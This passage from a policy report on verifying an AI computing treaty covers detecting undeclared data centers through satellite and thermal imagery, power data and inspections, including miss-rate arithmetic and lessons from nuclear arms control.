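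### When two methods miss the same site

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. Suppose that optical images miss 30% of undeclared sites and electricity data also miss 30%. If the misses are independent, then

share missed by both = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Combining two detection methods helps less when the same sites are hard for both to find. If each method misses 30% of sites and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But suppose that 20 out of 100 sites are so well hidden that neither method can find them, and that each method independently misses one in eight of the other 80. Each method still misses 30 sites, but both now miss the 20 hidden sites plus one or two of the others. The combined miss rate is about 21%, more than twice the first estimate.

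A government hiding a data center can plan against both visual images and electricity data, even though the two rely on different physical evidence and Koopmanschap and Barten call them independent. It could put the computers in an old mine, cool them with seawater and generate the power on site. Each choice would remove some of the evidence, and a third method that also relied on detecting outdoor equipment would add little.

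Methods that fail for different reasons are more useful. A mountain can hide coolers from satellites and aircraft, but a technician could still report the site, and a chip maker's sales records could still point to it. These methods also have unknown miss rates. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

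Dividing the computers among several sites could also help a government hide them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers that train one model together. Each site would need only about 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart argue that a determined government could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%.

But the government would then have to hide 20 sites. Even if analysts had a 90% chance of missing each one, they would have only about a 12% chance of missing all 20, assuming the misses were independent. The analysts' advantage would largely disappear if the same disguise worked at every site, or if the government put the chips in existing data centers.

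### What it means to find nothing

If a search finds no hidden site, a treaty member still needs to know how likely it is that one exists. Let p be the probability of a hidden site before the search, and m the probability that the search would miss it. If inspectors have cleared up all the false alarms, then

probability after finding nothing = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

The table shows the result for an initial probability of 20%.

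| Chance of missing a hidden site | Chance that one exists after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |

A treaty member cannot judge how reassuring a search is without knowing what share of hidden sites it misses. A search that misses 9% would be reassuring, but one that misses 90% would leave the member almost as worried as before.

Measuring the miss rate would take a large test. In a test with 29 deliberately hidden sites, analysts would have to find every one to show, at the 95% confidence level, that they miss fewer than about 10%. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one group of researchers proposes ways to hide a data center and another proposes ways to find it. These exercises could reveal weaknesses, but measuring the miss rate would require real buildings.

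Nuclear treaties offer some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, but an undetected violation would not appear in that record. An earlier International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while under those inspections.

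The record also depends on what inspectors are looking for. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) describes reactors as easy to recognize from above, even at 30 MW of heat, about the minimum for a small weapons program. Centrifuge plants are hard to find because they are small, look ordinary and need no cooling infrastructure. A 30 MW data center falls between the two, since it gives off as much heat as the reactor but can occupy an ordinary industrial building.

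Governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in 1963 about the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. Daley argues that each side's number was a political judgment, not a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests because verifying a ban on them would have required intrusive checks.

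A computing treaty could likewise exempt sites below 10 MW. This would make the treaty easier to verify, but a site just under 10 MW could still reach the draft's training limit in little more than a day.

### From a suspicious image to an inspection

An image can give grounds for suspicion, but someone usually has to enter the building to confirm it. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors identify possible secret nuclear sites by combining voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own analysis, and then investigate those sites. They do this much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes such inspections politically easier.

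Investigators of a suspected data center could take similar steps:

1. Use archived images to find out when the building went up and whether its equipment suits its declared purpose.
2. Order new optical images and several weeks of thermal images, preferably on hot nights, when the coolers are most likely to be running.
3. Compare the results with power connections, permits and chip sales records.
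4. Ask the government for an explanation, then request an inspection if the answer is unconvincing.
5. Watch the site for trucks until the inspectors arrive.

The last step is difficult because chips are easy to move. Ten thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes, or seven truckloads of 25 tonnes. A satellite that passed once a day could miss every truck. The Federal Foreign Office suggests using satellites to watch for large trucks for a short period before an inspection, but few countries can redirect a satellite at short notice. Removing the chips would still leave racks, pipes and cooling equipment, which would take much longer to dismantle, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognize a data center immediately once inside.

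Existing treaties provide models for inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request a surprise "challenge inspection" when it suspects a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same right for facilities suspected of exceeding a computing limit.

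Inspectors could visit only a small share of the buildings that an automated search might flag. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, checking 10,000 false alarms would take more than 500 years. Analysts would first have to use further images and records to reduce the list to a few dozen.

A government might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, or as grounds for presuming that the government is hiding something. But some data centers run classified networks, so a government may have innocent reasons to refuse. In nuclear arms control, inspectors sometimes work under "managed access", which lets the host shield unrelated secrets.

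### Clouds, airspace and withheld images

Ordering a $300 image of each of 1,000 suspected sites every week would cost about $16 million a year. A large government could afford that, but many smaller treaty members could not. The Federal Foreign Office lists unequal access to images, doubts about their authenticity and a shortage of expertise among the main obstacles to using satellites for verification. Analysis can be hard to obtain too. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centers to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

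Cloud reduces the number of useful images. If one night in five is clear, a thermal satellite that passes every night will get about six usable images a month.

Aircraft and drones provide much better thermal images, but they need permission to fly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments are the most likely to hide large sites, and they can close their airspace. A treaty could guarantee flights. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, let members fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors. These included thermal cameras with a resolution of 50 centimetres, seven times finer than HotSat-2's.

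Governments can also restrict what satellite companies sell. Until 2020, US rules barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than 2 metres. In March 2025, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a program that supplied it with commercial images. A treaty member that depended on one foreign supplier could lose access to images during a dispute, when it would need them most. The risk is greater for thermal images, because SatVu has few competitors.

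Arms control treaties have dealt with some of these problems by making sites easier to observe. In the 1972 SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. The later START treaty let each side ask the other to open the roofs of garages that held mobile missile launchers. A computing treaty could similarly ban covers over coolers, or require an operator to shut down a hall while a thermal satellite passes overhead.

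### What remains unknown at a known site

Images are more useful for checking a shutdown than a power limit. The Federal Foreign Office says it is much easier to verify that a nuclear plant has stopped than to measure how much it produces, and the same applies to data centers. If a treaty required a site to close, a row of warm coolers months later would be strong grounds for an inspection. But warm coolers would not show whether a site limited to 100 MW was using 80 MW or 120 MW.

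Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that developers trained their AI models as they claimed, that the models have the required properties, that known data centers account for all their computing, and that nobody has hidden computers. Satellite images help mainly with the last task, because they do not show which chips are in a building, who is using them or what they are computing.

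A company can own a building while customers in several countries rent the chips. The owner's name in a permit does not identify those customers, who can change without any alteration to the building.

The purpose of the computing can depend on details visible only from inside the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors and cameras inside could check the connections, but the roof and coolers would look the same whether or not the chips were divided this way.

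Even a meter on the power supply might not show what the chips were doing. Training a model and answering users' questions can produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training by running it 20% more slowly.
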